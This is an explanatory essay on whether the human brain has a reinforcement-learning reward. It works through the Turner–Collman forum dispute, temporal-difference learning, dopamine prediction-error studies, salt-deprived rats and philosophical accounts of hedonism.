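# Whether the human brain has a reward in the reinforcement-learning sense, and whether hedonists are the people aligned with it

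## The dispute and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. When the program tries something, it receives a number, called the reward, that makes it more or less likely to do the same thing again. Brains seem to learn in a similar way. A hungry person who eats well at a restaurant will probably go back, and a child who burns her hand on a stove avoids stoves. Neuroscientists and computer scientists have exchanged ideas about this similarity for decades, and some now describe the brain, or a part of it, as a reinforcement learner. If they are right, a person would seem to have a reward in the same sense as a program does. That would raise the questions of whether people pursue that reward and what to call those who do not.

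Alex Turner and Joe Collman disagreed about this in the spring of 2022, in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Turner claimed that people who do not want to wirehead (stimulate their brain's reward circuitry directly) are unaligned with their own reward system. He wrote that some people are hedonists but many are not, so something other than the reward system must be steering their decisions. Collman replied, "There isn't an objective human reward signal that mirrors an RL agent's reward." He thought that if people do not maximise some signal in their heads, the sensible reaction is to stop calling it "the reward".

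The thread began on 14 April 2022, when a user asked how readers had most significantly changed their minds over the past year. Quintin Pope answered that he had become a lot more optimistic about alignment in the previous two weeks, partly because he saw human values as an "inner alignment failure", meaning that a training process rewarded one thing and produced creatures that want another. He saw two such failures. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not maximise it. Evolution also gave people reward circuitry, but people do not wirehead. Collman took this as the familiar claim about evolution. Turner answered that he meant the signals inside one person's brain over one lifetime.

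Pope and Turner had a practical reason to care. Pope argued that an inner alignment failure is the only process known to have produced human values, so alignment researchers should study how it happened and try to cause a similar one deliberately. If Collman is right about the individual case, the human lifetime is no longer an example of what Pope wanted to study, or at least should not be labelled an inner alignment failure. Collman himself suspected that not much else in their programme depended on the label. Discussion of the underlying question has continued since the thread. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls human brains "RL agents" in the relevant sense, while *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a contribution to the AIES conference on AI and ethics, lists "Do Humans Have Reward Functions?" among the reasons for pessimism about aligning AI to such functions.

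Neither Turner nor Collman denied that the brain contains signals that reinforce some behaviour and discourage other behaviour. They disagreed about what else must be true of such a signal for it to count as a reward in the RL sense, so the dispute depends a good deal on definitions.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

An RL problem consists of an agent and an environment. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then enters a new state, the agent receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. For example, a mouse at a fork in a maze (the state) turns left (the action) and finds a crumb worth 0.5 (the reward). The agent's policy specifies which action to take in every state, or the probability of taking each one.

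The reward signal is the number the agent receives at each step. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each situation. For a simulated mouse, a programmer might write "1 for a piece of cheese, 0.5 for a crumb, 0 for anything else". Mathewson (2024) points out in *The Reward Problem* that most RL researchers presume a meaningful reward signal is available at every moment in any environment. The signal most often comes from a function that a person wrote by hand. Mathewson expects RL to fail in the real world if someone has to write such a function for each new environment before the agent can enter it.

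Nobody wrote a reward function for a real mouse. In standard RL the reward reaches the agent as an input from outside, so it is unclear where an animal's reward comes from and what receives it. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* reports a 2013 argument by Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the field, that animals receive no such input. They have to infer how rewarding their perceptions are and then generate the signal internally. On this view, the "agent" of RL theory corresponds to a homunculus inside the animal's head, and the circuitry that computes the reward is part of that agent's environment, even though it is in the same skull. So if we ask whether a person maximises reward, the RL agent may be only part of that person.

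An agent that always took whichever action brought the largest immediate reward would do badly at most things worth doing. RL theorists instead judge a policy by its return, the sum of future rewards with the later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the mouse at the fork can reach the crumb on the left in one step, or a piece of cheese on the right in three. With γ = 0.9, the left turn has a return of 0.5 and the right turn 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so the better policy turns right. With γ = 0.6, the right turn has a return of only 0.36, so the better policy turns left. The reward function is the same in both cases. Anyone who claims that a creature maximises its reward, or fails to, therefore has to specify the time span and the discount, and people who make the claim about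 humans rarely do.

The agent cannot see its future rewards, so it estimates them. Its value function, V, gives the return it expects from each state onward. (Theorists also use "value function" for the true expected return, which the estimate approaches if learning goes well.) Value and reward often differ. For example, a chess program might receive a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. One move before an unstoppable checkmate, the winning side's position has a reward of 0 and a value close to 1. In everyday speech, "rewarding" covers both. A pay rise, for example, is rewarding mostly in the sense of value, because it leads to other things.

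### The prediction error

The agent has to improve its estimates somehow. In temporal-difference learning, a method that brain researchers have found especially useful, it does so by comparing two successive estimates. The comparison yields the prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent was in state s, for which it had predicted a return of V(s). It then received the reward r and arrived in the next state, s′. The sum r + γV(s′) is a better-informed estimate of what s was worth, because one of the rewards has now actually arrived. If δ is positive, things went better than predicted; if δ is negative, worse. The agent then shifts its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

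V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

where α, the learning rate, determines how large a part. In many algorithms the same δ also adjusts the policy, so that a positive error makes the action just taken more probable next time.

For example, suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets a piece of cheese. The cheese gives a reward of 1, γ is 1, so nothing is discounted, and α is 0.5. The state s is the moment after the sound, and s′ is the end of the trial, when no more reward is coming and the value is 0. The mouse starts with no expectations, so V(sound) is 0. On the first trial, the error at the cheese is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(sound) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The next two trials follow the same calculation.

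| Trial | V(sound) before the cheese | Reward | Prediction error | V(sound) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

The cheese is as good on the fourth trial as on the first, so the reward stays at 1. The error halves with each trial. Once the mouse predicts the cheese perfectly, the error is 0 and the mouse learns nothing more from the cheese.

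If the experimenter withholds the cheese on the fifth trial, the reward is 0, but the error is 0 + 0 − 0.9375 = −0.9375. The error at the sound also changes with training. If the mouse cannot predict when the sound will come, and we hold the value of the moments before it at 0 (a common simplification), the error when the sound arrives equals the current V(sound). This is 0 on the first trial, 0.5 on the second and 0.75 on the third, although the reward at that moment is always 0. After enough training, the error occurs almost entirely at the sound, although the reward still comes with the cheese.

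If a mouse's brain cell fires strongly at the first piece of cheese and barely at all at the fiftieth, a scientist has some reason to call its activity a prediction error and little reason to call it the reward, unless the mouse is just full. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely parallels the prediction error, according to an essay on brains and AI in the magazine Asterisk, so it matters which of the two quantities people mean by the brain's "reward signal".

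### Three jobs of the word "reward"

Even with the error set aside, people use "reward" for three things, and an argument can slide from one to another without anybody noticing.

One role of the reward is to update the learner. The reward enters the prediction error, and the error changes the value function and the policy, which changes how the learner behaves. This is a causal claim, so it would be just as true of a badly chosen number unrelated to what the programmer wanted.

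Reward is also used to score policies. Theorists define the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected return, and engineers compare two programs by the reward each collects. Reward used this way is a standard, which requires someone to apply it, or at least a reason for choosing it over other standards.

An agent aims at reward if it chooses the option that brings more reward because it brings more reward. Turner proposed a test for this in a later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer would choose the reward that normally follows eating pizza, without the pizza, over a pizza that brought no reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways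 to get it. The test therefore works on agents whose inner workings nobody understands, but it is looser than what most people mean by trying to get something.

In practice, the number used to update a program can differ from the number used to score it. When DeepMind trained a program to play Atari games in 2013, its engineers replaced every gain in points with 1 and every loss with −1 during training, because the games used such different scales. To report how well the program played, they used the real game score. Neither number shows what the program was aiming at, if it was aiming at anything. If engineers switch learning off, a program continues to play as it has learned to, and they can still add up its reward, but the reward no longer changes anything in the program.

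In textbook RL, the same number usually both updates the agent and scores its behavior, and textbook writers often write as if the agent aimed at that number too. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", a line that *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes near its opening. The words "so as to" could describe the purpose of the person who built the learner, the criterion by which a theorist judges it, or the learner's own purpose. The ambiguity does little harm in a simulated game, because the programmer wrote the reward function to be the score, and a program that has learned the game well will behave, for most practical purposes, as though it wanted a high score.

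Turner came to think that the ambiguity does real harm elsewhere. In a passage that *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes, he denies that deep RL agents (those built from large neural networks) will come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also denies that reward, properly understood, expresses how good an outcome is. In his view, reward updates the agent mechanically, "chiseling cognition into the agent's network". A note he added in September 2023 limits his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the learner adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it gets and does not plan with a model of the world. The reply that quotes him accepts both denials as true and important, with some narrowing. Its title refers to the researchers who try to make AI systems more capable, because they are the ones who want the reward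 to go up.

No programmer wrote a reward function for the brain, and no engineer totals its score. Turner and Collman disagree mostly about whether a signal that updates a person's brain also sets a standard for that person just by doing so.

### The brain's two systems, wireheading and inner misalignment

The names for the parts of the brain in this debate come from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. He divides the brain into two parts. As Asterisk presents his account, one part, the learning system, consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It can do little useful at birth, and over a lifetime of experience it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work.

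The steering system consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, with contributions from other regions such as the pallidum. Evolution fixed most of its wiring. It runs the reflexes that an animal needs from birth, and it sends the learning system "supervision signals" that govern what that system learns and when. These signals respond to immediate things such as food, warmth, play and company, because an animal that learned only from evolution's ultimate results, survival and reproduction, would die before it could learn from them. The Asterisk essay compares the signals to the reward functions that engineers use to train AI, but describes them as much more diverse and elaborate, and different from species to species. More strictly, the steering system's circuitry would correspond to the reward function, and the supervision signals would correspond to the reward signal. The essay also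 says that Byrnes's theory is far from validated in its details.

Turner also used "steering system" to mean genetically hardcoded circuitry that provides rewards when certain hardcoded conditions hold, and he stressed that none of it is learned. He wondered whether Collman had been using the term more broadly, for whatever makes a person choose one plan over another. In an adult, that would include much that the learning system has acquired, and a claim about being misaligned with it would mean something quite different.

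Wireheading is producing the reward signal directly instead of through the things that normally cause it. The name refers to a wire into the brain. A program could wirehead by writing a large number into the place in memory where its reward is stored, and a person could do it with an electrode in the right spot. If Barto is right that the RL agent sits inside the head and receives its reward from the circuitry around it, brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life, as *AI Alignment and Human Reward* observes, whatever else that life contained. Hedonism is the pursuit of pleasure, and a hedonist may live for food, music and company but still refuse an electrode. Turner mentioned hedonists and people who want to wirehead in neighbouring sentences, almost as one group.

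Inner misalignment is a trained system's pursuit of something other than the objective on which it was trained. Suppose that programmers reward an agent for reaching the cheese in a maze, and in every training maze the cheese happens to lie in the upper right corner. The agent may learn to head for the upper right corner. Nothing in training reveals the difference; when the programmers move the cheese, the agent runs past it. The fault here does not lie in the reward function, which specified cheese correctly. (Had the programmers rewarded the wrong thing in the first place, alignment researchers would speak of outer misalignment.)

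To apply the term, one has to identify what the system now pursues and the objective from which that pursuit departs. In the maze, the programmers can read the objective off their own code. For a person, Turner located it in the steering system. Collman had trouble with the idea from his first reaction in the thread, before the discussion turned to hedonists or electrodes, because he could not see what defines the intended goal when an individual human is being trained.

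## Which brain signals behave like a reward

To check whether anyone pursues the objective that Turner located in the steering system, we have to find the signal that carries it. The usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical that affects how neurons learn. Many of the neurons that release it are in two small midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and their fibres run to the striatum, the frontal cortex and other areas.

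*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) lists earlier evidence connecting dopamine with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine are addictive partly because they prolong dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it. Rats will press a bar to send current through an electrode in the dopamine pathways, and they often prefer this to food and sex. Animals on drugs that block dopamine are slower to learn that pressing a bar delivers food. This evidence connects dopamine with learning from reward, but it does not show whether dopamine acts as the reward, the value or the prediction error.

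### What the monkeys' neurons did

Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice.

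When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time, so the brain must have stored when to expect the juice as well as whether to expect it. Later experiments changed only the timing. When the juice came half a second early or late, the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. Their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late.

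The prediction error in the worked example of the mouse and the cheese changed in the same way as the neurons' firing, whereas a reward signal would have continued to occur when the juice arrived. Schultz and colleagues therefore concluded that the neurons signal a prediction error.

The same idea explains blocking, an older finding about learning. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

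The recordings do not show where the reward term, r, comes from. Schultz and colleagues listed access to a measure of reward first among the things a brain would need to compute the error. Their model assumes that this measure reaches the ventral tegmental area, where the neurons add it to the change in the prediction. In their simulations, they set r to 1 by hand at the moment of reward.

It is also impossible to recover r from the burst alone. On the first trial, the juice might contribute a reward of 1 without changing what the monkey expects. After training, the light brings no reward but raises the expected return by 1. Both give an error of 1, and the neurons respond to both with a burst. The response to a completely unexpected drop of juice comes closest to measuring r directly, because every prediction in the model is then zero and the error equals the reward. That response might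 show how large the reward is, but it doesn't show where the reward comes from.

This complicates the idea of wireheading with an electrode. Suppose a current makes the dopamine neurons fire as they would for a prediction error of 1, regardless of what the animal predicted. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted value of pressing the bar rises by 0.5 at every press without limit. With an ordinary reward of 1, it would level off at 1 because the error would shrink as the prediction caught up. Real electrodes may not override the neurons' calculation so completely, but if one did, the animal would be giving itself a false prediction error rather than a large reward.

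### Byrnes's answer: innate circuits supply the reward

Byrnes thinks that r comes from the steering system. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he says that the hypothalamus and brainstem get metabolic information directly from the body. They also process sights and sounds in parallel with the cortex, without relying on what it has learned. Asterisk gives the superior colliculus as an example. This mostly innate visual region can pick out motion, faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is. For a baby to find faces rewarding from the start, some region like this has to recognise them.

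According to Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had built many specialised rules into those regions and left the cortex fairly uniform. But those regions also manage reflexes, so their variety of cells is only weak evidence about reward in particular.

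Studies of individual circuits are more helpful. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help produce an unpleasant state during isolation, which drives the animal to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that combine an animal's drive state with social contact to control mating.

These studies show that the hypothalamus helps to control what an animal seeks. Byrnes's account also requires it to supply the reward that trains the rest of the brain, but there is less evidence for that. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on how needs such as hunger regulate themselves, traces the pathway for food. The hypothalamus monitors glucose and signals from the stomach, and it sends fibres to several regions, including the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area. This connection could carry a reward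 signal, but the essay offers only a guess about its effect, which is that it "presumably" changes how those neurons fire and so makes food more or less desirable.

Innate circuits are also limited in what they can recognise. Suppose a young scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. Asterisk attributes much of her shame to a negative signal from the steering system, but that system has no concept of a scientist or of admiration.

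Byrnes proposes that the learning system contains circuits called Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering system, such as goosebumps, crying or running away. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought will be overall. If certain thoughts have often come just before crying, the crying assessor learns to respond to those thoughts. The steering system can then react to the assessor's output without interpreting the thoughts themselves.

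The assessors first estimate what a plan would probably lead to, such as a lot of eating. The hypothalamus and brainstem then determine how much that prediction affects the plan's appeal. Predicted eating makes the plan more attractive if the animal is hungry and less attractive if it is too full.

### The rats that had never needed salt

The best-known evidence for a two-step arrangement comes from an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Byrnes first discussed it in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a post he now says has lots of mistakes, and returned to it in 2024 in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

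Robinson and Berridge gave rats a dose of very salty water immediately after a lever appeared in their test cage. The rats found the water repulsive and learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then made the rats salt-deprived for the first time. When the lever appeared again, the rats went towards it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it.

*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* found much the same with places instead of levers. On alternate days, rats drank a salt solution in one compartment and water in the one next to it. They then chose between the compartments with nothing to drink in either. Rats short of sodium preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt, and normal rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the experimenters swapped which rats were short of sodium, the preferences swapped too.

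Robinson and Berridge's rats changed their behaviour without any new doses of salt, which a simple temporal-difference learner would not do. Suppose that salty water has a reward of −1 and that training has brought the value of the lever to −1. If the rat's body then changes so that salt has a reward of +1, the stored value is still −1, so the learner avoids the lever until it has tasted the salt again. With a learning rate of 0.5, one new dose would raise the value to 0 and a second to 0.5.

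One explanation is that the rats plan. A rat that knows that the lever leads to salt can imagine the salt and respond to the thought of it in its present state. The other explanation, which *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* prefers, is that the brain stores a separate value for each kind of reward and combines them with weights that depend on the body's needs:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

Here V₁ might be the expected return in salt, V₂ the expected return in sugar, and so on, and each w is how much that return currently matters. As long as the policy stays the same, this formula gives the correct value for any weights, because the expected total of the weighted rewards is the weighted sum of their separate expected totals. If the lever predicts one unit of salt, its value is −1 when salt has a weight of −1, and becomes +1 as soon as the hypothalamus changes the weight to +1.

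One reason given in the essay for preferring this explanation is that insects, which have no cortex to plan with, also adjust what they seek to what their bodies need. A commenter on the essay thought it more likely that the rats were imagining the outcome. The rats' change of behaviour fits both explanations, but it rules out the idea that a rat learns a separate habit for each bodily state by trial and error, since these rats had never experienced the new state.

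The rats' behavior shows that the brain does something more sophisticated than storing one value for each cue, but it leaves open whether the brain has a single reward. Collman might take it as evidence that there is no fixed reward for a person to be misaligned with, but a reward function can depend on the state of the body as well as on the outside world. If "state" includes the rat's sodium level, then "salt is good when sodium is low and bad when it is high" is a single reward function that never changes. Schultz and colleagues also assumed that the reward value of a stimulus depends on the animal's internal state.

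### A reward that depends on the learner's beliefs

Byrnes concedes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that the brain's reward signal mixes bodily facts with learned predictions, which causes more trouble for Turner. In textbook RL, the reward comes from the world and does not depend on what the agent believes, while the prediction of reward comes entirely from what the agent has learned. Byrnes says the brain fits this description of prediction but not of reward.

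His example is a person who thinks of eating a salty cracker. The cortex has learned that crackers of this kind contain salt. The brainstem detects that the body is low on salt and sends a positive reward for the thought. The brainstem can measure the body's need for salt, but the cracker is only predicted to satisfy that need, and the prediction could be wrong. If somebody had secretly swapped the cracker for an unsalted one, the thought of eating it would get the same reward.

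Turner stressed that nothing in the steering system is learned. On Byrnes's account, the circuitry is not learned, but some of the information that enters it is. Two people with identical steering systems could therefore get different rewards for the same plan because they had learned different things.

Songbirds seem to provide a real case. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that dopamine neurons in the bird's brain respond to whether each note comes closer to the tutor's song or moves further from it. The tendency to copy a tutor is innate, but the song the bird copies is learned, so a bird with a different tutor would presumably get the same signal for different notes. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it performs the song as it has learned it.

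The learner's beliefs and memories partly determine the signal. It can still be called a reward, but this dependence makes it harder to treat the signal as an outside standard against which to measure what the learner wants.

### Dopamine neurons that differ

Schultz and colleagues described the dopamine neurons they recorded as fairly uniform, with each type of response appearing in 55 to 80 percent of them. The neurons fired in much the same way for a morsel of apple as for a drop of juice, but did not show such bursts for a puff of air on the hand or saline in the mouth. New and surprising things also made them fire, though usually only the first few times. A group of neurons that all send the same signal to much of the brain looks very much like the single number in RL theory.

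Later recordings have made dopamine neurons look less alike. In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues reported on more than 300 of them in mice making decisions in a virtual maze. Besides responding to reward, different groups of neurons carried information about different things the mouse was seeing or doing. The differences are greater in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, according to Asterisk. Each kind sends its signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns associations. A fly could therefore learn several things at once from several teaching signals.

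Some dopamine signals may have nothing to do with reward. In 2025, Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues described one such signal, an action prediction error, in mice learning to match sounds to movements. The error is the gap between the action an animal takes and how strongly it already tends to take that action in that situation. The gap is large the first time a mouse turns left at a certain sound and small by the hundredth time. Such a signal strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing, whether or not it turns out well.

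Greenstreet and colleagues found the action prediction error in the tail of the striatum, its rear part. Mice could not learn to get rewards from this signal alone. Ordinary reward prediction errors had to establish the right action first, and the action prediction error then helped to make it a stable habit. So a dopamine signal with no reward term partly shapes a mouse's behaviour. If people have one too, then some of their habits do not come directly from reward, and it would be odd to ask whether those habits are aligned with reward.

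Other researchers doubt that dopamine carries reward prediction errors even in the cases that seem clearest. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that dopamine helps animals learn what causes rewards by looking back from each reward to the cues before it. The animal would learn how often a cue comes before rewards, compared with how often the cue occurs overall. A temporal-difference learner instead estimates how much reward usually follows a cue.

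Whether a cue predicts a reward is a different question from whether it may have caused the reward. Suppose an animal hears a bell ten times a day and gets food after only one of the rings, but never gets food without the bell. The bell is a poor predictor of food, since food follows it one time in ten, but it is a good candidate for a cause because it came before every meal.

The two accounts often predict the same dopamine activity, so researchers have looked for cases where their predictions differ. In one such test, published in 2025, Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues trained mice to expect a reward after a cue and then gave them extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice's anticipatory licking and dopamine response to the original cue both fell. When a second cue preceded the extra rewards, neither changed. The researchers argued that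 these results contradict the backward-looking model, but that temporal-difference learning can explain them if the mice keep track of the time between trials.

Even if the backward-looking account were right, the brain would still need something like r. An animal cannot look for the causes of everything that happens to it, so something has to mark juice as an event worth explaining. Byrnes's innate circuits could do that just as well as they could supply a reward. But the account would remove the main reason to think that the brain runs the particular algorithm that the word "reward" comes from.

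### The case for a common currency

People who think the brain does use a single scale usually argue from the choices we make. A person can decide between a meal and an hour of sleep, or between more money and a safer job, which would be hard to explain unless the options had something in common. Sripada (2026) argues in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that they have value in common, meaning that the brain represents how good or bad each option is on a single continuous scale. A currency has to show how much better one option is than another, which a ranking cannot do.

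Part of his evidence is from brain scans, which show that activity in the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of what the researchers offer, whether that is food, money, attractive faces or moral outcomes. This activity also predicts how people will trade one against another. He also points to models that add up advantages on different dimensions, such as a car's cost, safety and style, to explain both what people choose and how long they take to choose it.

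Finally, he argues that a brain without a common scale would need to store a separate rule for every trade-off between two goods, and revise many of these rules whenever one good got better or worse.

This is good evidence that the brain compares options on something like a common scale, at least some of the time. It is weaker evidence about reward, because the activity in the scans follows an option's expected value (V in the RL equations). A brain could calculate V from several separate rewards by weighting them at the moment of choice, as the salt-deprived rats may have done.

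Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, question whether the brain represents value even as a common scale for choice, although the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value in particular experiments. One of their arguments, as Sripada reports it, is that policy-gradient methods in RL do not need to estimate the value of each option. For example, an agent that learns to play rock, paper, scissors this way ends up choosing each move a third of the time, but those frequencies don't measure how good each move is.

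Sripada replies that such an agent still needs a single scale while it learns. After each round of practice, the algorithm strengthens or weakens the agent's tendencies according to the total reward from food, safety and everything else. He concludes that every RL algorithm uses a common currency, either when the agent chooses or when it learns.

This reply is more useful to Turner than the brain scans are, because it puts the single number in the learning process, where reward belongs. But it is about algorithms, and applying it to people requires showing that the brain runs such an algorithm and that the same number trains all of it. Sripada cites evidence of RL in attention, working memory, movement and self-control, but each of these could learn from its own signal, just as each compartment of the fly's mushroom body has its own dopamine neurons. He acknowledges that the evidence is contested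 and that some researchers explain several of these abilities without RL.

Even on his account, parts of the brain may lack a common scale. He imagines one system that values option A at 12 and option B at 4, and another that has learned a policy and recommends B. The second system gives no number to compare with the 12. He proposes that the brain values each system as a source of advice, based on how accurate, fast and effortful it has been, and then follows the better one. Some evidence supports this. People plan more carefully when more money is at stake, but only in tasks where planning improves the result. But the value the brain gives each system is different from the reward that trained it.

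Like Byrnes, Sripada thinks the reward function is partly innate, and he also thinks experience fills in the details. His slides, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, give the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan's innate likings include spending time with his father and friends and watching displays of athletic skill. Through these, he becomes attached to the team as a child, and the team itself then becomes a source of reward signals. If this is right, an adult's reward function depends a good deal on where and with whom he grew up.

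The strongest doubts about a common scale come from inconsistent choices. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, question whether any such scale exists. One well-known problem is the similarity effect. Suppose employers are evenly split between candidate A, who has a good personality, and candidate B, who works hard. A third candidate, very similar to A, then applies. About half of the employers still choose B, but the other half are now split between A and the newcomer. B is now about twice as popular as A, although neither has changed.

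Sripada answers that this refutes only theories in which people have fixed, consistent preferences. If the brain works out each option's value on the spot, by attending to one quality and then another, A and the newcomer will split the wins whenever attention falls on personality. This seems a fair answer as far as choice is concerned. But it means an option's value depends partly on what else is on offer and where attention goes, so people's choices are a poor guide to any fixed quantity they might be maximising.

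### One number or many

Turner responded to this sort of evidence by saying that it does not matter whether the feedback is one number or many. He is largely right about learning, since many signals can train a brain at least as well as one, and they may be necessary. Schultz and colleagues themselves thought that an animal in a realistic environment would need signals with many components. An animal that learned only from a single error signal, without any record of what had caused it, might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. If Turner only means that innate signals train people and that people end up wanting other things, the number of signals does not affect his claim.

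It does make a difference if he also means that people fail to maximise their reward. Suppose that food and company each produce a separate signal. One week gives a person 5 from food and 2 from company, and another gives 3 from food and 6 from company. The second week is better, by 9 to 7, if the two signals count equally, but the first is better, by 17 to 15, if food counts three times as much. Someone trying to maximise their reward therefore can't choose between the weeks until the weights are fixed.

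Turner could make a weaker claim. If a person turns down an option that would increase every signal, she is not maximising them under any set of positive weights. But most choices don't include such an option. An electrode in one pathway would increase one signal, but she might miss out on food and company, so whether she gives up reward by refusing it depends on the weights.

The brain might set the weights itself. In the model by Schultz and colleagues, information from many regions converges on the dopamine neurons, which turn it into a single number and broadcast that number widely. If the human brain does this with all of its rewards, its wiring determines the weights, and a neuroscientist could in principle measure them. If it works more like the fly's brain, with different signals going to different learners, the rewards may never be added up anywhere.

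If we inferred the weights from people's choices instead, a person who refuses the electrode would have a low weight on the signal it produces, and Turner's claim that she is misaligned with her reward system could never be true.

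## Whether pursuing pleasure is pursuing the reward signal

If the brain does combine its rewards into one signal, with weights that a neuroscientist could measure, we could ask who comes closest to maximising it. Turner seems to think hedonists do. But hedonists pursue pleasure, so he is right only if more pleasure means more of the reward signal.

The word "hedonism" also covers more than one view. Ethical hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Psychological hedonism holds that people's only ultimate desires are for their own pleasure and the absence of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* quotes the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham asserting both, but a person can accept either without the other. An ethical hedonist might think that most people waste their lives chasing fame for its own sake, which psychological hedonism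 rules out. Someone who believes that people only ever chase pleasure might also think this is a pity.

Turner's "hedonist" most naturally means someone whose own ultimate desire is for pleasure, whatever other people want. He can't have meant psychological hedonism, because it applies to everybody and he said that many people are not hedonists. He probably didn't mean ethical hedonists either, since someone can believe that only pleasure is good and still spend her evenings on work she hates.

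### Garson's two kinds of psychological hedonism

The philosopher Justin Garson argued in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (2016) that psychological hedonism is ambiguous. According to one version, inferential hedonism, a person wants anything other than pleasure only because she believes it will bring her pleasure. She wants a soft bed because she infers that it will feel good, and would stop wanting it if she stopped believing that.

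According to reinforcement hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for anything, but each desire lasts only because of its association with pleasure. The association has to be real, but the person doesn't have to believe in it. It can also arise in the imagination. Garson's example is a monk who wants sex all his life and never has it. The reinforcement hedonist explains that the monk enjoys thinking about sex, and that this enjoyment sustains the desire. Similarly, a person can keep wanting revenge because she enjoys imagining it, even though she knows she probably wouldn't enjoy taking it.

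Reinforcement hedonism can be true of someone when inferential hedonism is false. Imagine a father who wants his daughter to recover from an illness for her sake, and would still want this if he knew he would never hear how she was. Inferential hedonism is false of him. But suppose his concern for her would have faded over the years if neither her happiness nor the thought of it had ever given him pleasure. Then pleasure has maintained his desire without being what he desires. With "reward" in place of "pleasure", this is very close to Turner's picture of most people, so a reinforcement hedonist could agree with Turner that people want things other than what trained them.

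Garson rejects inferential hedonism partly because of an argument by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson. Parents could have evolved to look after their children through an ultimate desire for the children's welfare, or through a desire for their own pleasure and a belief that looking after children is pleasant. The second design has an extra part that can fail, since a parent who lost the belief would lose interest in the child. Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so entrenched that no evidence could change it. Garson answers that a mutation could still prevent it from developing. This gives the first design a small advantage, but evolution does not always produce the better design, and Garson does not claim that the argument is decisive.

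His evidence for reinforcement hedonism comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who thinks two systems control an animal's behaviour. One consists of goals and beliefs about how to reach them, and the other of reflexes and habits, which mostly serve the body's needs. Because the first system can easily adopt goals that harm the body, the animal needs something to keep the two systems consistent. Dickinson thinks pleasure and pain do this by changing how much the animal values a goal.

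In one experiment, Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous a few hours later. The next time the rat could get sugar water, it still went for it, but quickly lost interest after a taste. Its reflexes had already connected sugar water with nausea, but its goal changed only after it tasted the water again and felt sick.

The salt-deprived rats in the previous section, by contrast, approached the lever before tasting any salt in their new state. A reinforcement hedonist could say that the rats enjoyed imagining the salt, but nobody has shown that they did. So a feeling can change what an animal wants, but it is less clear that such a change requires a feeling.

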